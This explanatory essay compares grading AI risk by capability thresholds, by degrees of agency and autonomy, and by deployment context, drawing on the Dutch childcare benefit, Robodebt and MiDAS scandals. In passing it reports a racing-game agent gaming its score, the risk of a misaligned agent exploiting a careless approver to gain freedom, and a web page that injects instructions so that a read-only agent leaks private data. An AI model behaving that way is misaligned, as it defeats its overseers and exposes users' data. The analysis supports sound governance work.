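OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions would also prevent some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work on their own defences. Defenders often need to demonstrate an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Because attackers use the same ability, a threshold defined by that ability alone cannot separate the two groups.

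Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, the levels that correspond to the policy's rows for known and novel weapons. To reach CB-2, a model would have to replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing a new weapon. A well-funded team could then complete the whole process, from design to dissemination, without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

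This definition compares the model with what people could do without it. If thousands of people had the same skill, a model that matched them would add little, since a well-funded team could hire one of them. The result depends heavily on the baseline, and Anthropic suggests using a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. A fixed date means that small improvements add up, whereas with a moving baseline each new model could stay in the lower grade because last year's was nearly as good.

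### Capability, risk and compute thresholds

Developers rarely explain why they set a capability threshold at a particular level. Koessler and colleagues propose deriving it from a risk threshold, a limit on the acceptable likelihood and severity of a harm. Analysts would model how an AI system could lead to the harm, then set the capability threshold at the level where the risk would exceed that limit, given certain safeguards.

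Suppose a government decides that AI may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, and analysts expect 20 groups a year to seek a model's help with one. Each group's chance of success can then rise by at most about 0.1 ÷ 20 = 0.005 percentage points, or one in 20,000. The capability threshold is the amount of help that would cause this rise. If safeguards turn away nine groups in ten, only two get help, and the model could raise each one's chance by one in 2,000 before the total reached the limit. The numbers are invented, but where a capability threshold should sit does depend on the number of attackers and the quality of the safeguards, which tests of the model's abilities do not measure.

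A developer could skip the intermediate step and apply the risk limit directly. Koessler and colleagues see advantages in such a limit, since a company that names an acceptable risk in advance will find it harder to justify accepting a higher one later. But a strict limit would also reward whoever produced the lowest risk estimate. They would therefore use risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to determine them, and would keep capability as the main trigger and compute as a first filter.

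A model can cross a capability threshold while the risk it poses is still low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's position as of 15 July 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold for automated research. These findings are compatible because METR describes the threshold as an early warning. If models crossed it only when the risk was already high, there would be no time to build safeguards.

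Anthropic's threshold for automated research is also unusual in that it can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, if automation plausibly explains much of it and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute, used three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

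On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's reasons as "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier the company had published its view that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the second route grades the company's research as a whole. That route depends on forecasts of what later models will do, and a scheme that graded only individual models could not include it.

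The second route gives earlier warning but leaves the company more room for judgement. METR calculated that the figures in Anthropic's private report implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2, and most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the line by July. Anthropic had revised the definition on 8 July to clarify that a steady overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Its explanation, that the threshold should capture progress feeding on itself, is coherent, but the company was redefining a line it was close to crossing. A provider has the same conflict of interest when it states its own product's intended purpose. Outside reviewers such as METR are a partial remedy.

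OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a broader threshold, which would limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base it mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also does not specifically measure capabilities related to weapons or hacking. Like compute, it could show that a model deserves a closer look, but evaluators would still have to find out what was dangerous about it.

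### Article 51 and a biology model outside it

The EU AI Act uses a compute threshold to help identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 51 puts a model in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, and presumes that it does if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a fragment of data), so a model with 500 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 3.3 trillion tokens. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks such as people using them to develop biological weapons.

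The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under Annex XIII, the Commission should consider factors including the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its market reach. It therefore takes agency and scale of use into account alongside capability, much as it considers many variables under Article 7 when adding to the list of high-risk uses.

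*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) tests these rules on a specialised model. ESM3 takes part of a protein's sequence, shape or function and predicts the rest, so scientists can use it to design proteins that do not exist in nature. Anyone can download the smallest version.

To estimate the danger, they divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building it and turning it into a weapon. They made these ratings themselves from the model's documentation, which is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. They also acknowledge that their scheme combines obstacles such as finding materials and avoiding detection into a single step. Other researchers doubt that today's biological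 tools add much to the real-world risk.

Even if the danger is real, ESM3 appears to fall outside the systemic-risk class, which covers only general-purpose models. The Commission's non-binding guidelines suggest two signs that a model is general-purpose: training with more than 10²³ operations and the ability to generate language, or images and video from text. ESM3 generates protein data. This is odd because Annex XIII lists biological sequences as a type of input or output to consider, yet a model that handles only those sequences may never be assessed under the annex.

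Qureshi and colleagues state that even the smallest version exceeds the lower compute line, with 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations. That figure looks too high. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, and with the 771 billion training tokens they report, the rule of thumb gives about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations. For the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, it gives about 4.5 × 10²³, much closer to the published figure. If that figure is too high for the smallest version, the version that anyone can download misses the compute test as well as the language test, and the gap is wider than they claim.

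They suggest several changes. The Commission could read "general-purpose" more broadly and then designate ESM3, or it could drop the language test from its guidelines. Lawmakers could go further and allow the Commission to designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose.

A defender of grading by capability can fairly reply that the Act never tested the capability in question. Its filters measure breadth and size, and a small, narrow biology model may be dangerous. But ESM3 might not get a high grade from direct tests either. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns people with basic training, while ESM3 is mostly useful to people who already have some expertise. The higher threshold requires help with the whole process. Qureshi and colleagues point out that a jailbroken chatbot could supply much of the missing knowledge. The two models could then be dangerous together even if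 each passed its own test.

### Harms below every threshold

A broader objection is that capability thresholds cover only a few catastrophic dangers. Neither Rotterdam's fraud score nor a hiring tool that rejects women would come near any threshold in the three frameworks. Small-scale fraud also falls below most of them. Meta is a partial exception, since its framework includes a threshold for scams that a model runs from beginning to end and that cause widespread economic damage.

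The developers reply that they never meant their frameworks to be complete. Anthropic writes that its policy is "not designed to be comprehensive" and that it deals with other harms through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. This is a convincing defence of the policy, because a chapter on hiring would add little to a document about pandemics and sabotage. It also implies that capability thresholds cannot rank AI risks in general, since most of the systems people encounter would share the lowest grade.

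This limit matters more when governments build on the frameworks. GovAI notes that they have served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU AI Act. The EU also has use-based tiers that cover welfare and employment, but a government that adopted only capability thresholds would need other laws to protect people from a biased hiring tool.

Developers could try to extend the thresholds downwards. Jackson and colleagues model phishing as an example with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that analysts update as evidence arrives. They examine how AI makes messages more convincing, tailors them to their targets and increases their number. But they also have to consider how attackers behave and how well defences work, which tests of a model's abilities cannot measure.

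## Grading by degree of agency

Tests of a model's abilities don't show how people will run it. A programmer who approves each of a coding agent's commands can stop a bad one in time, but nobody can if the same agent works alone overnight. Suppose the agent runs 500 commands a night and one in a thousand would do damage. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one damaging command is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. A programmer who caught nine in ten of the bad commands would reduce that chance to about 5 percent.

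The agent's makers also have trouble foreseeing which commands it will run. A conventional program follows steps that a programmer wrote, whereas an agent receives a goal and selects the steps. If it has ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, it can take 10²⁰ different routes, far more than anyone could test. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) describes a system trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners. It left the track and drove in circles indefinitely, earning a high score without finishing the race. The same freedom can produce good surprises. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, one of its winning moves had at first looked puzzling. Companies want agents partly because they can find solutions that people would miss, and this benefit comes with some loss of foresight.

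The case for grading by agency rests on two problems. As a system chooses more of its own means, its makers can foresee less of what it will do. Its choices are also harder to stop when fewer people have to approve them or carry them out.

### Four characteristics of agency

Chan and colleagues wrote for researchers who study fairness and accountability in algorithms, a field best known for its work on harms such as biased hiring and policing. They argue that the field should also prepare for systems that need less and less human direction, and they present this increasing agency as a concern the field shares with AI safety. The harms they expect include some of the field's existing concerns, such as the concentration of power in a few technology companies, and some problems better known from AI safety, such as systems that exploit flaws in the goals people give them.

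They do not divide software into agents and non-agents. In their account, a system has more agency the more it has of four characteristics, especially in combination:

- underspecification, or how far it can achieve a goal without anyone specifying how
- directness of impact, or how far its actions affect the world without a human in between
- goal-directedness, or how far it acts as if its makers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective
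- long-term planning, or how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future

For example, a researcher using a search engine for a literature review has to type the queries, choose the papers, follow up their references and write the summary. A more agentic system would need only the topic and would find and compile the papers itself. The researcher would save a lot of work but would no longer decide which papers were relevant.

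People can use the list to compare two versions of the same tool, but not to rank systems that differ in several ways. A trading program might buy and sell without asking anyone but plan only a second ahead, while a planning program drafts ten-year strategies that a board has to approve. The trading program has more direct impact, and the planning program does more long-term planning. Chan and colleagues call for ways to measure agency but do not say how to weigh one characteristic against another.

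Chan and colleagues criticised the draft EU AI Act for grading AI systems by their data and setting while ignoring the development of agentic systems, which might be dangerous in themselves and could spread to many sectors. The final Act partly addresses this criticism, since Annex XIII lists autonomy and access to tools among the factors for designating a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk. Chan and colleagues also suggest that society might agree on a level of agency above which a system could not operate in sectors such as energy, finance, health care and criminal justice. Their paper is mostly about anticipating harm and offers this idea tentatively. The idea also depends on use, because the limit would apply only in those sectors.

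### Agency versus autonomy

Agency and autonomy are different properties, and a system can have a lot of one and little of the other, although people often use the words as synonyms. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator. Chan and colleagues call them autonomous but say they lack agency, because they stay inside the factory and affect only the product they make. Of the four characteristics, autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact.

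Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish autonomy from agency. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Agency is the capacity to form an intention, in the loose sense of an impetus to act, and carry it out, so it depends heavily on the agent's tools. In their example, an agent that can only use a calculator but constantly processes large numbers of sums in the background, without supervision, has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

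The calculator agent shows why autonomy alone is a poor guide to risk. Nobody supervises it, but the worst it can do is get a sum wrong. The harm from that error depends on the application, and could range from a nuisance in a household budget to a death if the sum sets an insulin dose.

Researchers have not settled on one set of components either. Lassiter and Bent note in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) that "agent" still has no standard definition. Their survey uses five dimensions, two of which, learning and the ability to stay consistent over time, have no direct counterpart among Chan and colleagues' four. A legislator who wanted to grade systems by agency would first have to choose between such lists, and the choice would change which systems ranked highest.

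### Four scales and four graded systems

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) give the most detailed scale in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They compare seven definitions of agents from computer science and derive four dimensions, each graded from 0 to 5: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They adapt the autonomy scale from one that engineers use for self-driving cars.

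| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Has no goal | Cannot perform a task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one automated task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one specific task |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks; the principal must be ready to take over at any time | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters a group of closely related tasks |
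| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works across domains that need different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances; the principal oversees the rest | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard | Works in most domains of human thought |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Generates its own goals and interprets vague ones | Does every human cognitive task |

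Efficacy measures how strongly a system can change its environment and how much that environment matters to people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish three environments. A simulated one is closed off and often easy to reset, like a game. In a mediated one, the system affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output or act on it. In a physical one, it handles tangible objects without a person in between. They combine these with the amount of change the system can cause:

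| Impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |
| Constrained (minor, local, temporary) | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Intermediate (substantial, lasting) | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Comprehensive (close to full control) | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Below the top row, the matrix amounts to adding 1, 2 or 3 points for a system's impact to 0, 1 or 2 points for its environment. Moving from a mediated to a physical environment therefore raises the grade as much as moving from minor to substantial impact.

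Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply the four scales to AlphaGo, two language-model systems and Waymo's driverless car.

| Dimension | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

AlphaGo chooses its moves without oversight, but it can affect only a simulated game. ChatGPT-3.5 can influence what people think and decide, but it cannot act online by itself. Claude gets a higher autonomy grade than ChatGPT because it can carry out long sequences of actions, and a higher efficacy grade because it can control a browser and send commands to other software. The car has the highest autonomy and efficacy of the four, though it can do little besides drive.

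Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not combine the four grades into a total, so their scheme cannot be used to rank Claude against the car by how dangerous they are. They use each dimension to inform a different decision. Autonomy indicates how closely to monitor a system, goal complexity how to check that it is doing what people want, and generality whether rules should cover one sector or many. Of the four dimensions, they connect efficacy most directly with the level of risk. They describe the EU AI Act's risk-based approach and sector-specific rules as valuable and offer their scales as a way to improve both, so they are not claiming that agency should decide a system's risk class.

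### Deployment context inside efficacy

Efficacy includes deployment context by definition, because it depends on how much the environment matters for human life and well-being. Suppose Waymo's engineers run the driving software in a simulator before they put it on the road. The software has the same abilities and the same freedom to choose its route in both places, but on the matrix a system with intermediate impact gets E.2 in a simulation and E.4 on a real street. The higher grade is correct because a real crash can kill people, but only the place of use has changed. If efficacy turned out to predict harm well, much of that success could therefore count as evidence for grading by use.

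The scales also measure capability. Efficacy depends on how much control a system can exert within its environment. Goal complexity depends on the tasks it can manage, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating from the time or number of steps people need for the same tasks. This overlap matters when comparing use, capability and agency, because it leaves autonomy as the only one of the four dimensions that clearly belongs to agency alone. It is not a problem for a descriptive profile, which is meant to include whatever regulators need to know.

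The matrix also ranks effects that pass through people below similar physical effects. It gives E.3 both to a robot vacuum cleaner, which has minor, temporary effects on a physical environment, and to a system that causes substantial and lasting changes in people's lives through officials who follow its advice. This is hard to defend as a ranking of risk, and it is why welfare scores look fairly harmless on these scales.

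Treating mediated effects as safer makes some sense, because a person who reads the output may notice that it is wrong. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes a similar assumption in its advice on using AI for cyber defence. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the actions that carry the least risk when automated are often those that advise a human instead of affecting a system directly. But the matrix gives mediated effects the same credit whether the reader is a security analyst, who has the training to question the advice, or a caseworker with hundreds of files, who may simply follow the score.

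Software that acts on other software does not fit well into any of the three columns. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that recommends trades with one that carries out transactions worth millions. The second works without a human intermediary but does not handle physical objects, and the same is true of a coding agent that deletes a customer database. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade Claude as acting mainly in a mediated environment, while acknowledging that its tools let it affect the world more directly.

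The matrix also omits the number of people affected. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that building an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users can dramatically increase its efficacy, but the matrix doesn't account for this increase, which matters most for recommender algorithms. They call the grades heuristics, say that the weights may need adjusting, and suggest adding speed, scale and reversibility. These additions would make efficacy a better measure of risk, but they would also make it less a measure of agency and more like the full formula of exposure, failure, severity and correction.

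### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues avoid much of this overlap by grading autonomy separately. Their central claim is that a developer can choose how autonomous an agent should be, even when its capabilities and environment are fixed. To show this, they describe one agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents on its user's computer. The user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT. The five levels of autonomy correspond to five roles for the user:

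1. As an operator, the user plans and directs the work, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user edits a shared plan and divides the tasks with the agent, and can take over its work at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and does the work.
4. As an approver, the user steps in only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants to take a consequential action.
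5. As an observer, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch, but cannot otherwise intervene.

The example supports their claim because the model and its tools stay the same throughout. They concede that capability and environment still influence autonomy. This is clearest at the upper levels, since a developer can make a capable agent ask permission more often but can't expect a weak one to finish a difficult project alone. Chan and colleagues add that agency may emerge as models become more capable, even if nobody designs it in. Autonomy is therefore a design choice within limits that capability helps to set. The test that Feng and colleagues propose reflects this by assigning a level according to how little help the agent needs to succeed.

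Treating autonomy as a choice has a practical advantage over grading by capability. A company cannot easily remove a model's knowledge of hacking, but it can require approval before the agent connects to an outside server. It can also require this for one customer and not another.

Whether requiring human approval reduces risk depends on what the approver does. Feng and colleagues compare an observer-level agent that can earn money by itself with an approver-level agent that needs one simple approval to do the same. Only the first would pass a test of fully independent performance, although the two pose similar risks. Feng and colleagues also warn that a bored user may approve requests without reading them, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this to gain more freedom.

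Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent operates. A certificate would apply only to a particular set of tools in a particular environment, so the developer would have to renew it if either changed. The developer would have to prove how the agent behaves, which is different from proving that it is safe. Like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, Feng and colleagues treat their scale as one input to a judgement about risk.

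### Full autonomy as a dividing line

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that "risks to people increase with the autonomy of a system", because a user who gives up more control has fewer ways to prevent harm. They divide autonomy into five levels. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on how the program runs. At the second, the model chooses between paths. At the third, it selects a tool and its inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to continue. At the highest, it writes and runs new code.

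Mitchell and colleagues draw the line at the top level because an agent there can write its own code, and so could create a security breach that its developers never anticipated. At the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can block dangerous functions such as communication with outsiders. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit from full autonomy that would justify the danger. They consider semi-autonomous agents a better balance of risks and benefits, and do not object to agents in general.

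They collected claims about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news articles, grouped them under 14 values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how autonomy affects each value. They did not count harms. Risks to safety, security and privacy grow with autonomy. Autonomy can raise or lower efficiency, since an accurate agent saves time while a faulty one leaves its user to trace a chain of errors. Other risks exist even at the lowest level of autonomy. For example, a person can become emotionally dependent on a humanlike chatbot that takes no actions. Their analysis therefore supports using autonomy as a warning sign for certain harms more than as a way to rank all AI risks.

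An example from Mitchell and colleagues shows the same limit. In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and discovered the error. Mitchell and colleagues reasonably conclude that human judgement can prevent a catastrophe. But these computers had little autonomy, since they only warned people, who then decided what to do. The error was dangerous mainly because the computers were used to warn of a missile attack.

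Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues also oppose full autonomy in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), but they define it differently. Their scale has three levels: systems that achieve goals people set, systems that adapt to changes in their environment, and systems that develop their own objectives. A system is fully autonomous if it is at the third level and has no responsible human oversight. A coding agent that writes and runs programs to fix a list of bugs could count as fully autonomous under Mitchell and colleagues' definition, depending on how strictly its developers constrain it. It would not count under Adewumi and colleagues' definition, because people chose its goal.

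Adewumi and colleagues make an exception for weapons, arguing that a lethal weapon at the second level of the autonomy scale would already threaten humanity's existence if it lacked responsible oversight. So for the most extreme danger in their paper, a system's use can matter more than whether it reaches the top of the scale.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also reject full autonomy as a goal, but they make an exception for a well-aligned system with limited capabilities and no effect outside a contained environment. Feng and colleagues likewise think that observer-level agents may be justified in a closed environment. These conditions make sense, because a fully autonomous player in a sealed-off video game is safer than an approver-level agent with access to a power grid. A ban on full autonomy would also leave most of the grading undone, since regulators would still have to rank all the less autonomous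 systems.

### The NCSC's interim guidance

Security agencies have emphasised autonomy in their practical advice. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from four other countries published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It advises organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value, because these may be less risky. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies warn that greater autonomy can increase cyber risk and recommend using agents mainly for low-risk, non-sensitive work. Organisations have to judge the intended use before they can apply that recommendation.

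The NCSC followed with interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the advice was that organisations should first assess how much autonomy a system needs and what could go wrong. The NCSC planned to replace it with formal guidance. In *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, Heaton (2026), a technology consultant, writes that the NCSC distinguishes agents with a human "in the loop", which only make suggestions; "on the loop", which act with approval; and "out of the loop", which act alone.

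Autonomy comes first in this process, but two agents with the same autonomy could still need very different controls. *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, from the British accountants' institute ICAEW, says that organisations should consider an agent's autonomy together with their own appetite for risk. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* adds that they should then examine the safeguards already in the model and add more where a failure would have unacceptable consequences.

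Many of those controls limit what an agent can reach. Heaton describes four levels of network access, from the whole internet to none, and a "blast radius", meaning everything an agent can touch, including its passwords and data. An organisation can reduce this radius without changing how often the agent asks for permission. Heaton also warns that an agent with read-only access can leak secrets if a malicious web page tricks it into putting private data into the next address it visits. Requesting a web page is an action, even though such an agent might look like an observation-only system, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would grade E.0.

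The NCSC's order makes sense for an organisation deciding how to set up an agent. The organisation already knows what the agent is for and has often bought the model from someone else, so autonomy is one of the few things it can still change. A regulator comparing thousands of systems, however, cannot treat their purposes as given.

### Human responsibility

Chan and colleagues discuss critics who call AI agency a myth that hides the people behind a system, including its designers and the often poorly paid workers who prepare its data. If a newspaper reports that "the agent deleted the files", readers may forget that a company chose to give it access. This worry applies especially to a risk grade based on agency, which could suggest that the danger comes from the software alone.

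Chan and colleagues agree that people remain responsible, but they do not accept that agency is a myth. They point out that the law can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, even though the employee chose how to act, and that a company can be held responsible for its software in the same way. They also want people to examine the commercial pressure and company culture that shape a developer's decisions. They argue that people who assume software can never have agency may not notice when they are handing over their own.

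Part of the argument for grading by agency is that makers cannot foresee everything a highly agentic system will do. A company could use this as an excuse after an accident, but the excuse is weak if the company knew the system was unpredictable and released it anyway. A high agency grade, given before release, would make it harder for the company to claim surprise.

Particular people also have to be responsible for an agent. The NCSC warned in earlier guidance that agents may act faster than humans can review their actions, Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports. Security.NL's *Brits NCSC*, a Dutch news report on the agency's position, lists what an organisation must settle before giving an agent access to real systems: who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who examines incidents and who can stop it. The NCSC considers an agent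 unready for use if nobody can understand, monitor or control its actions.

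## Welfare algorithms and severe harm from simple systems

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a computer model to choose which applications for childcare benefit its staff should check by hand. The model could not refuse or reclaim benefits itself, but it was part of an anti-fraud policy that drove families into debt and brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. Two other systems, Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, ran largely without staff, but they followed rules that a clerk could have applied with a calculator. If systems this simple can do severe harm, such harm does not require a high degree of agency.

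### The Dutch childcare benefits model

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit. The tax authority pays it in advance and calculates the exact amount later, so a family can end up owing money. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the benefit covers up to 96 percent of childcare costs for families on low incomes and 33.3 percent for those on high incomes. A poor family therefore has more to repay if officials cancel the whole benefit.

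The Dutch data protection authority's *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* describes how the childcare benefit model worked. Staff trained it on earlier applications that they had classed as correct or incorrect. This produced a scorecard with several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the nursery. Each month the model used the scorecard to give new applications and changes to provisional awards a risk score between 0 and 1. The 100 highest-scoring cases went to officials, who could hold back a payment and ask for documents but could not see which indicators had produced the score.

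One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The tax authority dropped it in October 2018, after retraining showed that it no longer helped predict errors. The regulator found that using the indicator had been unlawful and discriminatory. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office singled out low income households for extra fraud checks* (2021) reports that income was another criterion, which the tax office defended by citing a statistical link between income and wrongful applications.

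In *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights measured how unequally the checks fell on people of foreign and Dutch origin. The model selected people of foreign origin 8.39 times as often as people of Dutch origin in 2014, and 5.74 times as often in 2018. These ratios are not error rates, because they do not show how many of the selected applications were in order.

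According to Amnesty International, parents could fail a check over a missing signature or a late contribution to the nursery's bill, and officials would then stop the benefit and reclaim everything already paid. Debts easily reached tens of thousands of euros. If parents labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, the authority automatically accused them of intent or gross negligence and refused to let them pay in instalments. Some families lost their homes, and some marriages broke down under the strain.

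By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 each. By 2025, the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and redress was still under way.

### The model and the recovery policy

Loof (2024), in *‘Toeslagenschandaal’ en ‘DUO-debacle’*, argues that families' ruinous debts came from the recovery policy, not from the algorithm that most accounts of the scandal blame. Under that policy, officials reclaimed a family's whole advance over a small gap in its records. Loof, a legal scholar who chaired the human rights institute's panel in three rulings on parents' complaints, accepts that the algorithm discriminated by nationality. But it checked applications before the authority paid an advance, so if anything, it kept families from receiving too much and having to pay it back.

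The institute reasoned similarly in one of the rulings that Loof discusses. It found that being selected only meant that the mother had to supply information and undergo a check, but that officials were disproportionately severe in punishing any mistake the check uncovered.

The number of cases supports him. At 100 a month, the model would have selected about 7,200 applications in six years, far fewer than the 42,000 parents who came forward. The true figure may be higher, because the tax authority also told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that staff in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8. Even so, many families probably came under suspicion in other ways. One was CAF, a programme led by people, in which staff investigated childcare providers and agencies they suspected of organised fraud. College voor de Rechten van de Mens found that people of foreign origin were 16.10 times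 as likely to be caught up in CAF in 2014, almost twice the model's ratio.

Loof separates the model from the recoveries a little too sharply. The model also scored changes to provisional awards, so some of the parents it selected were already relying on the money, and a delayed payment alone could be serious for them. Officials who reviewed a high-scoring case could also label the parent a fraudster.

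The Dutch case is weaker evidence against the model than people often assume. If the authority had kept the same scores but reclaimed only the part of the benefit that a family could not account for, the discrimination would have remained, but a missing receipt would have cost the family only the value of that receipt. Most of the severity came from the deployment context, particularly from what officials did after the model had scored the families.

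### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the calculation led more directly to the debt. The welfare agency, Centrelink, pays unemployment and other benefits fortnightly, and recipients report their earnings for each fortnight. The tax office holds earnings figures from employers, often as annual totals. From 2015 the government compared the two sets of records by computer and asked people to explain any difference. If someone did not reply, or could not find old payslips, the system divided their annual income equally among 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

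An invented example shows the flaw. A woman is unemployed and claims benefits for half the year, then works for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each, earning A$26,000. Averaging that over the year's 26 fortnights gives her an income of A$1,000 in each, including those in which she earned nothing. The system would then treat her as having hidden earnings while on benefits, although every report she made was true.

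Before the scheme, compliance officers investigated these differences themselves, handling roughly 20,000 cases a year, and could ask an employer for missing details. At its height, the automated scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to prove that they did not owe the money.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), a class action in the Federal Court of Australia, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them. None of the debts had a legal basis, but some of the sums may have been right, because averaging gives the correct answer for someone who earned the same amount all year. Nobody knows exactly how many were wrong, because checking would have required the fortnightly records that the scheme did not use.

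The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, promised refunds in 2020 and agreed to pay a further A$112 million to settle the class action. In September 2025, after the commission revealed how much officials knew about the scheme's legal problems, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval.

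### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency went further and automated the finding of fraud with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), introduced in October 2013. The system looked for discrepancies between people's claims and their employers' records. In some cases it spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks of that quarter, which is the same mistake as Robodebt's over a shorter period.

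The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether he had deliberately given false information. He had ten days to answer. Many questionnaires went to old addresses or to online accounts that people had stopped using after finding work. If the claimant did not answer, the system recorded a finding of fraud without anyone looking at the file. Michigan's penalty was four times the overpayment, so a person accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

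After lawsuits and political pressure, the agency reviewed 62,784 fraud findings and published the results in 2017. The system had made 40,195 of them alone, and 85 percent of these were wrong. Staff had played some part in the other 22,589, and 44 percent of those were wrong. The agency refunded about $21 million. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process, and the state settled for $20 million later that year.

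### Harm with a person in between

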